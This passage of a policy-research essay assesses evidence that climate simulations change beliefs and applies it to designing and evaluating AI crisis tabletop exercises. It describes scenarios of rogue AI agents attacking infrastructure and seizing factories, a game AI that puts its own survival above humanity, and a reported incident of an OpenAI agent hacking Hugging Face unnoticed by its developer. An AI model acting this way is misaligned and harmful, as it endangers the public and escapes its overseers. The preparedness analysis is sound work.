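The changes in participants' hope and in their plans to cut their own footprint weren't statistically significant. The MBA students answered 13 questions that the other groups didn't, and their answers to five of these changed significantly. Five such changes are more than chance would normally produce. Support for ending fossil-fuel subsidies changed the most, rising from 3.21 to 3.61 out of 4 among 28 students.

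A separate focus group shows how easily participants' satisfaction can be mistaken for evidence of change. The project's evaluator, who is also one of the article's authors, talked to six students immediately after they had played the simulation at the end of a course on climate change. They were "overwhelmingly positive" and said the game gave them hope. Yet hope was one of the feelings that hardly changed in the surveys, which covered many more people. The six students may have felt more hopeful, but an organiser who had heard only from them would have expected a much larger effect on everyone else.

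*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) covers 949 participants in 37 sessions. According to UMass Lowell (2026), they included members of Congress, mayors, foreign service officers and executives in energy, technology and finance. After the session, participants were better at identifying the policies that cut emissions most, such as carbon pricing and reducing methane, and popular measures that achieve little in the near term, such as planting trees. They also said that climate change mattered more to them personally and that they felt more able to act on it.

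This is the most relevant study for anyone planning an exercise for powerful people, and the knowledge results are encouraging because demand effects are unlikely to explain them. But it is another before-and-after study, and only about 290 participants, fewer than a third, completed both surveys. Some of the 37 sessions were workshops in which nobody played a role. Leaders used En-ROADS in both kinds of session, so they might have learned just as much from the model without the mock conference.

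### What leaders did afterwards

The researchers also interviewed 42 of these leaders, and most said they had taken or planned action. Some mentioned cutting their own emissions, and others mentioned introducing an internal carbon price, a charge a company applies to its own emissions when it compares investments. In an earlier study of the same programme, *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, Noiseux and Coleman found that every interviewee intended to act, including one who planned a $100 million fund for clean technology.

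A fund that size would matter far more than a change of a few points on a survey, if it exists and the simulation led to it, but an interview can't establish either. Someone who attends a climate workshop and then agrees to discuss it with the organisers may already have been planning the fund. It would be more useful to know how many of their planned actions participants had carried out a year later, and how many similar leaders who never attended had done the same.

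This is easier to check with politicians because so much of what they say is public. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compared almost 1.7 million tweets from 140 policymakers who had used the model and 447 who hadn't. Using En-ROADS was associated with more tweets about the urgency and scale of climate change, and about the most effective policies. Those who chose to take part already tended to tweet more about the climate, which would bias a simple comparison. The increase in tweets about urgency and scale remained when the researchers controlled for each politician's usual habits and for events that affected everyone in a given month.

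That check rules out the possibility that En-ROADS merely attracted people who always talk about the climate, but something else could have led them both to attend and to tweet. A senator who has just joined an energy committee, for example, might attend a workshop and start tweeting about carbon prices in the same month because of her new job. Tweeting also takes very little effort. In *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?*, Page, Noiseux and Hemmila also set out to compare legislative work in the year before each workshop with the year after. More than 120 members of Congress had taken part by then. Legislative records would be a better test than tweets, particularly if the researchers also tracked similar members who hadn't attended.

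Companies have adopted the model too. System Dynamics Society's *System Dynamics Review volume 37, issue 4* (2022) reports that more than 2,600 employees of the bank HSBC had taken part. In Climate Interactive's *Corporations and System Dynamics*, a member of the sustainability team at HSBC's American subsidiary describes three years of using En-ROADS to engage colleagues from areas such as credit risk and procurement. A summary by the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative says wide participation by employees helped the bank, but the paper it summarises was written partly by people who develop and evaluate the simulator.

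HSBC's continued use of the sessions is decent evidence that its managers were satisfied, since they probably wouldn't put 2,600 people through something they considered a waste of time. But we can infer very little from it about what the employees believe. To measure an effect on decisions, HSBC could introduce the sessions to its lending teams in random order and compare the loans approved by teams that had attended with those approved by teams still waiting.

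### What a plain briefing achieves

Officials also respond to ordinary information, so all these results need to be compared with that response. Economists have tested it with proper control groups and with more policymakers than any simulation study has included.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. No study of a role-play simulation has shown as clear an effect on government decisions.

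Reminder letters are an easy case because they are cheap and a mayor can order them. A briefing might achieve much less on a hard problem that involves several ministries, which is the kind of problem people design simulations for. Even so, the Brazilian result is a reason to compare an exercise with a briefing instead of with no intervention. Suppose 30% of towns would prepare for floods anyway, 40% after a briefing and 50% after a role-play. Researchers would need about 385 towns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the role-play's advantage over the briefing.

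Whether officials attend also matters. In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues sent local politicians in six Western countries different versions of an invitation to a webinar on climate solutions. They argue that politicians may avoid learning about new policies because they misjudge what voters want, expect the credit to come too late or distrust the source. Organisers of an exercise could vary their invitations in the same way to learn something about the officials who decline as well as those who attend.

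Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, gave policymakers and other development professionals the results of programme evaluations and recorded how their estimates of the programmes' effects changed. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

An invented example shows what the second mistake involves. Suppose an official expects a backup system to cut losses by 5%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a new study puts the figure at 10%. If both follow bell curves, her new estimate should be

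$$\frac{5/4^2 + 10/s^2}{1/4^2 + 1/s^2}$$

where *s* is the study's standard error. A precise study with a standard error of 4 should move her to 7.5%, but a vague one with a standard error of 12 should move her only to 5.5%. Someone who ignores the uncertainty will move about as far in both cases.

A vivid exercise could make that mistake worse, because players see only one of the outcomes that could have occurred. The preference for good news could instead make an exercise less persuasive, because most crisis exercises consist largely of bad news, which officials may discount in a briefing and perhaps also in a game.

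## How far the climate findings apply to AI crisis exercises

Nobody appears to have published a survey of what officials or executives believed before and after an AI crisis exercise. Organisers who expect their exercises to change minds therefore have to argue by analogy with climate simulations. The strength of the analogy depends on who plays in AI exercises, what they do and who decides what the AI does.

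### AI exercises with officials and executives

In Intelligence Rising, teams play states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, that compete to build more powerful AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* opens with former officials playing the game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described the game in the journal *Futures* in 2025, drawing on its facilitators' experience. Facilitators are well placed to report which strategies recur, but they can't observe what players believed before the game.

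The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on AI 2027, its forecast that superhuman AI will arrive by the end of 2027. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and the AI's abilities grow at the pace of the forecast. Sessions can last six hours or more. Adler played the AI in a session with about a dozen people, one of whom represented the entire AI safety community. He rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

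Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, take only two hours and need no preparation. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session. In the rogue-AI scenario that Smith and colleagues ran four times in 2025, the players advise the president as senior members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have started taking over factories.

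RAND has since run the format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

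Much less is public about the exercises AI companies run for their executives. According to *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026), the scenarios include a political revolt after a catastrophe and huge cyberattacks that the companies' own products make possible. OpenAI's spokesperson said its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable".

RAND's notetakers record the discussion, and its analysts then look for issues that come up repeatedly. This shows what the players thought was important, but not whether they changed their minds, because the notes don't compare their views before and after the exercise. For example, an official who calls for backup power systems in the second turn may have already supported them.

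### The argument by analogy

The argument from climate simulations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Climate simulations change participants' beliefs.
2. AI exercises share the features responsible for the change.
3. Officials and executives respond as the studied participants did.
4. So AI exercises will change the beliefs of officials and executives.

The French trial of the 2tonnes workshop showed that the first premise is true if a small change counts. But the workshop is not much like an AI crisis exercise, because it starts with a lesson on well-established facts and students play as themselves. World Climate, which assigns roles, is a closer match, but its evaluations had no control group. The 2tonnes trial is therefore the strongest support for the first premise, but relying on it makes the second premise harder to defend.

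The second premise also assumes that we know which features of the exercises change beliefs. If the cause is tense discussion with people who disagree, AI exercises have plenty of that. If people convince themselves by arguing for an assigned side, RAND's exercises may have little effect, because players represent the interests of their post without being bound by them. Some players had held similar posts in real life, and a former deputy secretary who plays a deputy secretary may make the same arguments she used to make at work. Self-persuasion is more likely in the AI Futures exercise, at least for the player who spends the day working out how a misaligned AI could achieve its goals.

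Third, players may come to support a measure because they see it succeed, as the French results suggest. Players in RAND's rogue-AI scenario never see their recommendations succeed, because the second turn is the same whatever they recommend in the first.

### Who decides what happens in the game

World Climate players get their feedback from C-ROADS, a model that researchers have checked against historical data and larger climate models. A delegate who expects her bloc's pledge to keep warming below 2°C can find out that she is wrong, and anyone can repeat the calculation. There is no equivalent model of an AI emergency, so the organisers of AI crisis exercises have to decide the outcome some other way.

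| Exercise | What determines the outcome | Do players' choices affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| World Climate | A tested climate model | Yes |
| Intelligence Rising | Players' moves and a facilitator's view of the odds | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Dice, a forecast, the player cast as the AI and a facilitator | Yes |
| RAND's rogue-AI scenario | A script | No |

An exercise's starting assumptions can greatly affect its outcome. One player has described two versions of the AI Futures exercise. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. Someone who had played only one version might conclude that governments can prevent a disaster or that they can't, depending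 on the version, without having seen any evidence about how worried the real governments will be.

They could still have learned something from the reasoning. The player explained the second result by saying that China has less computing power and international influence than the United States, so it had little to offer an American government that wasn't interested in a deal. Anyone can check that argument against the facts, and it could be right even if the game's ending was unrealistic. The player was less sure about another feature of the game, which lets AIs take over early by persuading people, since real AIs might not be that persuasive.

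Using a language model as the judge wouldn't solve the problem. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model would then determine both what the actors in a wargame attempt and "what becomes simulated reality". Matlin lists opaque rulings as one way such games fail, and argues that nobody should base policy or crisis plans on these games without a safety case that others can audit. A human facilitator's rulings can be just as opaque, but players can at least ask her to defend them in the debriefing.

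The contrast with climate games is only partial. C-ROADS calculates how a pledge would affect the temperature, but it doesn't predict whether India or the United States would actually make that pledge. A World Climate player who comes away believing that countries could reach a deal bases that belief on how the other participants behaved. And parts of an AI exercise can rest on good data. In the payments exercise, the control team could use records of past outages to decide how quickly shops run out of cash and how long banks take to restore their systems, but it would have to guess what the AI does next.

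A facilitator's confident ruling might convince some players as well as a climate model would, even if the ruling is unreliable, but others will discount it. Someone who had tried the AI Futures exercise complained that the results depended on a game master's rushed decisions. So it is hard to say whether facilitator judgement makes an AI exercise more or less likely to change beliefs than World Climate, though it does make the new beliefs less likely to be accurate.

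### What an uncertain scenario can still reveal

RAND has a good reply to this criticism. Girven describes the goal of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". An exercise can show that nobody has the authority to act, or that two agencies have incompatible plans, even if its scenario never happens.

In the rogue-AI sessions, for example, players who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as around Taiwan. Those who suspected terrorists wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, players thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government couldn't do all of these at once, so the players concluded that it needed a faster way to find out who was behind an attack. That conclusion holds even if rogue AI is very unlikely. The players also listed steps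 that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The European officials found that nobody had agreed in advance when a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent part of the exercise debating whether they were in one.

These findings are valuable partly because people can check them. If an official says that her government has no threshold for declaring an AI emergency, a colleague can look for one the next day. Some apparent gaps may be features of the scenario. For example, the European players had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT and had to depend on its developer's account of the risks. That could be a serious problem in some countries but much less of one in others, such as the UK, whose government's AI Security Institute tests AI models itself and helped develop the exercises.

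The scenario also affects how serious a gap in capabilities looks. Many of the American players thought their country's current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. But in the script, the AI had spread through computer systems around the world by the second turn. The same players might have been fairly optimistic if engineers had caught it in a single data centre.

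Officials also can't learn from an exercise which gaps to close first. Suppose a ministry has no plan for a payments failure or for hijacked factory robots, and can write only one. The choice depends on how likely each event is and how much harm a plan would prevent, and a script provides evidence of neither. RAND's reply therefore justifies a change in what officials believe about their own institutions, but not in how likely they think an AI disaster is.

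### Whether the players are comparable

The third premise is hard to test because an exercise "with officials" may include few of them. Across RAND's four rogue-AI sessions, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In one session all 11 players were officials, and in another only one of 12 was. If RAND had surveyed the players and published a single average, that average would mostly have reflected the analysts' answers.

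The officials who took part were not a random sample either. RAND first invited people from offices that deal with AI policy, then added agencies with national security responsibilities that AI might affect, and officials who had shown an interest in AI or been recommended by earlier invitees. This was sensible for an exercise that needed informed players, but their reactions may be a poor guide to how a finance minister who has never thought about rogue AI would react. Adler already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, so he wasn't a sceptic either.

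Climate research offers mixed evidence on how officials will respond to AI crisis exercises. Planners and local officials in several cities reported changes, while specialists in European climate policy showed little sign of learning. If AI exercises follow the same pattern, an official who knows about payment systems but not AI might learn more than one who writes AI policy. An exercise could also improve the AI specialist's understanding of payment systems.

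A few hours of play seem unlikely to change how dangerous executives at AI companies think their products are, because they probably know more about the technology than the person running the exercise and have a great deal of money at stake. But they may know much less about how a frightened government would treat them. A session with a former security official could correct an executive's assumption that, after a disaster, the company would still decide when to switch its model back on.

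### What is left to change in late 2026

Most officials will come to an exercise with very different information from what Smith and colleagues' players had in spring 2025. Those players had to imagine AI agents attacking computer systems without their developer's knowledge. In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed what its agent was doing only after someone had notified the FBI. Other sources said that the models had carried out in hours an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks.

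A month later, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. Public statements like this letter don't always reflect what executives believe, and some of the signatories sell security products.

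The American public is worried too. Wilkins cites a poll in which 63% of adults supported an immediate pause in AI development, and another in which about two-thirds had at least moderate anxiety about AI destroying humanity. These polls measured policy support and anxiety, so they don't show how likely people think a disaster is.

There doesn't seem to be an equivalent poll of officials. TIME reports that officials expect advanced AI to speed up surveillance, military research and hacking, and they have presumably followed the news about Hugging Face, so most of them probably already accept that AI could cause a serious cyberattack. An exercise can't raise agreement much when nearly everyone already agrees, as in the Dover survey, where 96% of participants already thought the city should take climate risks into account.

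Officials' beliefs about the response are probably less settled. Someone who is sure that AI can hack a bank may not know whether her ministry could order a model offline, or may assume that the developer would warn her. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that assumption, because a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. An exercise could make her work out what this means for her department. Her views on more extreme risks may also be open to change, in either direction. An official who became convinced in July that humans were about to lose control of AI might worry less after an engineer explained how the company had contained the agent.

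### When a change of belief is learning

World Climate's surveys include questions with established answers, so researchers can tell whether players understand the climate better afterwards. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a survey can show that an official's estimate has changed, but not whether it has become more accurate. An organiser who thinks the risk is high will be tempted to count any increase as a success, while a more sceptical one could conclude from the same figures that the exercise had misled people.

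Probability theory does say how far a session should move someone. Let *E* be the event that an AI emergency happens in the next five years, and *G* be what the official saw in the game. Her new odds should be her old odds multiplied by how much more likely she was to see *G* if an emergency is coming than if it isn't:

$$\frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(\text{not } E \mid G)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(G \mid \text{not } E)}$$

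If the organisers would have written the same attack whether or not a real emergency is coming, the last fraction is 1. An official who started at 10% should then stay at 10%, however bad the simulated emergency was. But the organisers may know something about AI that she doesn't. If they had a 90% chance of choosing this scenario if an emergency is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't, the fraction is 1.125, and her estimate should rise to about 11%.

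To justify a rise to 25%, she would need evidence that is three times as likely if the emergency is coming as if it isn't. The technical briefing might contain such evidence, for instance if an engineer showed that a current model could already break into a system like the one her country's banks use. Another player who had investigated a real attack might also supply it. But an invented death toll isn't evidence, so her reason for the increase matters more than its size. An official may have learned something if she says "the engineer showed us that the backup uses the same software", but is probably just describing the script if she says "it all happened so fast".

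### How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

AI exercises could raise players' estimates of the risk even if they shared none of World Climate's useful features, because imagining an event can be enough to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this on 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did students who had imagined Gerald Ford winning, though neither group had been given any new information about the election.

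Carroll attributed the result to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found similar effects for more personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance, although subscribing is much easier than reorganising a ministry.

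Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. When its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, students who imagined having the disease thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about it.

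If AI exercises work the same way, how much players come to fear a risk will depend partly on how easily they can picture it. A payments failure means declined cards and queues at cash machines, which are easy to picture, so playing through one should make it seem likelier. It is much harder to picture an AI gradually gaining influence because every minister relies on its advice. Officials who try and fail to picture this may leave less worried about it than when they arrived, even if it is the greater danger. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction in an AI exercise.

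Detail adds to the problem because it makes a scenario easier to picture, while every extra detail makes it less probable. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a deadly cyberattack in the next few years, a 20% chance that rogue AI agents would be behind it if it happened, and a 25% chance that such agents would also take over factories. The chance of the whole story is

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.005$$

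or half of one per cent. An official who has just spent two hours inside that story may give it a much higher probability.

Professionals make this mistake too. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be broken off. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario couldn't happen without the break in relations that the first group was asked about.

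The effect may be smaller in an AI exercise. Students in 1976 may have had only a vague idea of Carter's chances, whereas an official who works on AI can judge the likelihood of an attack by more than how easily one comes to mind. Everyone can also now picture a real example, the Hugging Face incident, so an invented one may add less. But the effect could be larger because Carroll's students only had to imagine a result, while players in a crisis exercise spend hours arguing about one with people who are treating it as real.

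An organiser could check for the effect before the players leave by collecting their estimates, asking them to spend ten minutes imagining in detail how the bank's staff stopped the attack on the first morning, and then asking for their estimates again. If an official's estimate rose from 10% to 25% during the exercise and then fell to 12%, most of the rise probably came from how easily she could picture the attack, because imagining the staff stopping it gave her no new evidence either.

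## What to expect from an AI crisis exercise and how to measure it

This table shows what to expect if twenty officials spend half a day on the payments exercise. Nobody has measured how such a session affects players' beliefs, so every expectation is inferred from research on other exercises and games. The rows run from the best supported to the least. The sizes are averages immediately after play, except in the last row.

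| Result | Expected change | Main basis | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of roles and gaps | Correct answers up by 10 to 20 percentage points | Knowledge gains in World Climate and the French trial | Small |
| Sense of urgency | Up by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations | World Climate and the Dover workshops, neither with a control group | Moderate |
| Support for a measure that works in play | Up by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 to 10 points | The French trial | Fairly large |
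| Estimated chance of a catastrophe | Anywhere from a small fall to a rise of about 5 points | Experiments on imagining events and on debating | Large |
| Decisions six months later | Usually none that the exercise caused | The French donations and the New England towns | Very large |

The last two rows are little better than guesses. Specialists would probably change less than newcomers, except on the parts of the problem outside their own jobs.

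### Roles and gaps

Learning who can close the payment system is ordinary learning, so it needs the least extrapolation, but a briefing might teach it just as well. The exercise has an advantage in revealing gaps that nobody has noticed yet, because nobody can write a briefing about those. The review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* describes a tabletop exercise that exposed major gaps and helped health staff understand their plans and the roles of decision-makers, although two hours was too short.

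On one occasion, emergency services were able to compare an exercise with a real emergency. Health services in Manchester ran two exercises in March 2017, and on 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their training about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the others rated theirs. But the two groups were about equally likely to say their main role had been clear (92% and 90%).

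The staff who hadn't practised may have relied on colleagues who had, so the exercises could have helped both groups. Still, staff feeling well trained is poor evidence that their roles were clearer to them. The type of exercise also seems to matter. Only five of the 13 respondents who attended the tabletop said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with 24 of the 28 who attended the other exercise, where staff practised their jobs in real time. Most AI crisis exercises are much more like the tabletop.

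*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, a small study of trainee emergency doctors, reports a more worrying result. Scores on a knowledge test went from 63% to 64%, while self-rated confidence rose from 2 to 4 out of 5. Only 13 people answered the second survey, so the test could have missed some learning. But an organiser who had asked only about confidence would have reported that the exercise was a great success.

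### Urgency, support and forecasts

An AI crisis exercise will probably increase participants' sense of urgency, but it may also increase their distress. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* compared a story game about a future altered by climate change with a placebo game. British players of the climate game felt more empathy, but also more anxiety, grief and helplessness. A crisis exercise that ends with the country in ruins could easily have the same effects.

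The evidence on policy support comes from a randomised trial, which makes it better in that respect than the evidence on urgency. It ranks lower because French students saw the results of a tax in a model of carbon footprints, whereas officials in an AI exercise would mostly see a control team's ruling. The belief that a measure works, which underlies support for it, may also last better for some measures than for others. Among students first surveyed before the workshop, Bradley and colleagues found that belief in the beef tax's effectiveness was still 7 points higher six weeks after the workshop (*p* = 0.05). For the flight ban, the difference was 1 point.

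Players' estimates of the chance of catastrophe do not reliably move in one direction after an exercise. Players may raise them because a payments failure is easy to picture, lower them because an engineer was reassuring, or move them towards whatever their role sheet told them to argue. An average change near zero could hide all three effects. Change in these estimates is therefore a bad headline measure, even though it is probably the one many organisers care about most.

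### Decisions

Manchester also provides the best example of an exercise affecting a decision. The region was still refining a plan that set out how many casualties each hospital should expect. Both exercises tested the plan, and the health services used it on the night of the bombing. One interviewee told Skryabina and colleagues that they wouldn't have used the plan without the confidence gained from the real-time exercise.

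That is one person's judgement, made months later, about a decision that went well, but it is believable. The circumstances were unusually favourable because the plan already existed, the people who would use it were in the room, and the emergency came while they still remembered what to do. An official who leaves an AI exercise with a general feeling that something must be done has none of those advantages.

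### Design choices and their costs

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing one primary aim, because several aims can pull the design in different directions. This advice is closer to accumulated experience than to proof, since it comes from 15 studies, only six of which reported enough to meet more than half of a standard quality checklist. Based on the table, a good primary aim for an exercise with twenty officials would be to find gaps in the response and get somebody to close them.

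The players should then have a concrete option that they can see working. The safest option is one whose success depends on the players, not on what the control team thinks an AI would do. For example, the officials in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran wanted pre-agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis. In the payments exercise, players could face the first hour without a threshold, then replay it with a rule that the finance minister takes charge once card payments have failed in three regions. The control team can then measure how long the players take to put someone in charge, instead of making up the result.

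The replay takes about an hour. Players will also be faster the second time because they have practised, so half of the sessions should start with the rule. A rule that speeds up officials' decisions can also lead them to make wrong decisions sooner. In some sessions the failure should turn out to be a routine software fault, so that players also see the consequences of a false alarm.

Assigning roles needs nearly as much thought. Since debaters drifted towards the side they had to argue, organisers should put equal numbers on each side of any question they plan to ask about, assign roles by lottery after the technical briefing, and record who played what. An official playing her own job shows how her ministry would really behave, but someone assigned that role by lottery may get it wrong, and the group may mistake the error for a gap. If the aim is to find gaps, I would be inclined to let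 people keep their own jobs and draw lots only for the positions they argue on contested measures.

Chambers and colleagues report that when an organisation isn't represented, the other players make wrong assumptions about what it can do. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes pandemic exercises whose participants often wanted more sectors represented, including private companies. In a payments exercise without a bank or an AI developer, participants will probably identify some gaps that don't exist. Seniority is a separate problem, because people are less willing to risk a mistake in front of their boss. Seating people of similar rank together helps, but it also separates the deputy minister from the engineer she most needs to hear.

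The debriefing needs a fixed start time, or the crisis will run into its time. In a four-hour session, a 30-minute briefing, two one-hour turns and 15 minutes of surveys leave 75 minutes for the debriefing and a break. The debriefing takes the place of a third turn, which players would usually enjoy more. The facilitator may also use the debriefing to tell players what they have learned. She can reduce this risk by first handing out a list of the consequences that the control team invented.

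Finally, the exercise should inform a decision already on the agenda, such as a review of the payments plan due in two months, and the official who will write the review should attend. This choice is the most likely to affect what happens later, but also the most likely to undermine the exercise itself. Rumore and colleagues value role-play partly because people can explore a dispute without political or financial consequences. Officials who know that the result will shape a budget may defend their departments instead. Tailoring the scenario to the decision also takes time and skill, and an organiser with strong views about AI could reasonably be accused of lobbying.

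### What one session can show

Twenty people are enough to show that the exercise taught them something specific. Suppose eight of them name the wrong body when asked who can close the payment system. If six of those eight get it right afterwards and nobody switches the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

An exercise with twenty people is also likely to expose a common misunderstanding. If one official in ten holds it, the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

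A small exercise is a poor way to show a shift in the group's average opinion. If first and second answers correlate at 0.67, a before-and-after survey of twenty people can reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.51 standard deviations. If officials' estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a change of about 10 points. The assumed correlation affects this threshold only moderately. *Optimizing climate change communication* reports a correlation of 0.75 between attitudes before and after a lesson, which would lower the threshold to 0.44 standard deviations.

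Missing answers make small changes even harder to detect. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, 30 of 52 participants completed both questionnaires. At that rate, an organiser with twenty players would have about 12 usable pairs of answers and could reliably detect only a change of at least 0.66.

A significant result from one session is also likely to exaggerate the effect. With twenty complete pairs, the observed change has to reach about 0.36 to be significant. If the true change is 0.2, the session has about a one in five chance of producing a significant result, and when it does, the observed change will on average be more than double the true one. The organiser also can't tell whether the change came from the exercise or from one persuasive participant.

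### How many sessions a comparison needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 between people who have played and people who haven't, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{0.16^2} \approx 610$$

That assumes everyone answers independently, which people who have just spent an afternoon arguing with each other don't. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by the *design effect*,

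$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of people in a room and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between rooms. For rooms of twenty:

| *ρ* | Design effect | People in each group | Sessions in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 610 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 730 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,200 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 1,780 | 89 |

The French results suggest that *ρ* was roughly 0.007, near the top of the table. The published *p* value for the beef tax implies a standard error of about 2.33 points, compared with 2.25 if every student had answered independently. The variance was therefore about 7% larger, which gives this value of *ρ* for an average workshop of 11 students. Officials might well influence one another more than the students did, because a minister's opinion carries more weight than a classmate's.

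Asking everyone the same questions when they register, some weeks before the exercise, would reduce the number of participants needed. If those answers correlate at 0.67 with the later ones, adjusting for them multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.67², or 0.55. The correlation will probably be lower over several weeks than over an afternoon, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the required sample by only a quarter.

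One programme is already large enough to make this worthwhile. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions in a year, with about 700 places in total. If nobody played twice and half of the sessions went into each group, a study with registration surveys could detect a difference of 0.17 at *ρ* = 0.01, or 0.20 at *ρ* = 0.05.

### An evaluation that organisers could run

The best arrangement is to let everyone play eventually and choose by lottery which departments go first. The others get a written briefing with the same facts and play six months later.

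| Time | Departments that play first | Departments that read first |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Survey | Survey |
| Day of the exercise | Half of the sessions answer before playing, half after | Read the briefing, then answer |
| Six weeks later | Survey | Survey |
| Six months later | Survey and check of records | Survey and check of records, then play |

Comparing the two halves of the first group shows the immediate effect of the whole session. Comparing players with readers shows what the game adds to the briefing, and the later surveys show whether that added effect lasts. An organiser who can't make any department wait can still randomise the order of survey and exercise, but she can't be sure whether any effects last.

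Several organisers would have to ask identical questions, and publish them with an analysis plan before the first session. They could take some of the wording from an existing survey of national security professionals about AI timelines and the probability of losing control of advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents the survey, and *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises it. Asking players the same questions before an exercise would show whether they were already unusually worried. The 111 respondents couldn't replace a control group, because they weren't randomly assigned.

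Pooling also hides differences between facilitators, who seem to affect the results somewhat. Rooney-Varga and colleagues found larger gains in hope when the project's own team ran World Climate than when self-taught facilitators did. In the French trial, fewer students left without answering when the facilitator was experienced.

The hardest part is getting replies at six weeks, when only 18% of the French students answered. Chambers and colleagues describe "cold" debriefings, held a few weeks after an exercise to give people time to reflect. Organisers could hold one at six weeks and collect the survey at the door. For departments that only read the briefing, they could hold a meeting about it instead. Six months is a reasonable time for a final check. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review, found that some gains in knowledge and perceived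 preparedness lasted that long.

Executives may be harder to survey than officials, because a company's lawyers probably won't want a written record of how dangerous its managers think the product is. A university could store the answers under code numbers and publish only averages, though some companies would probably still refuse.

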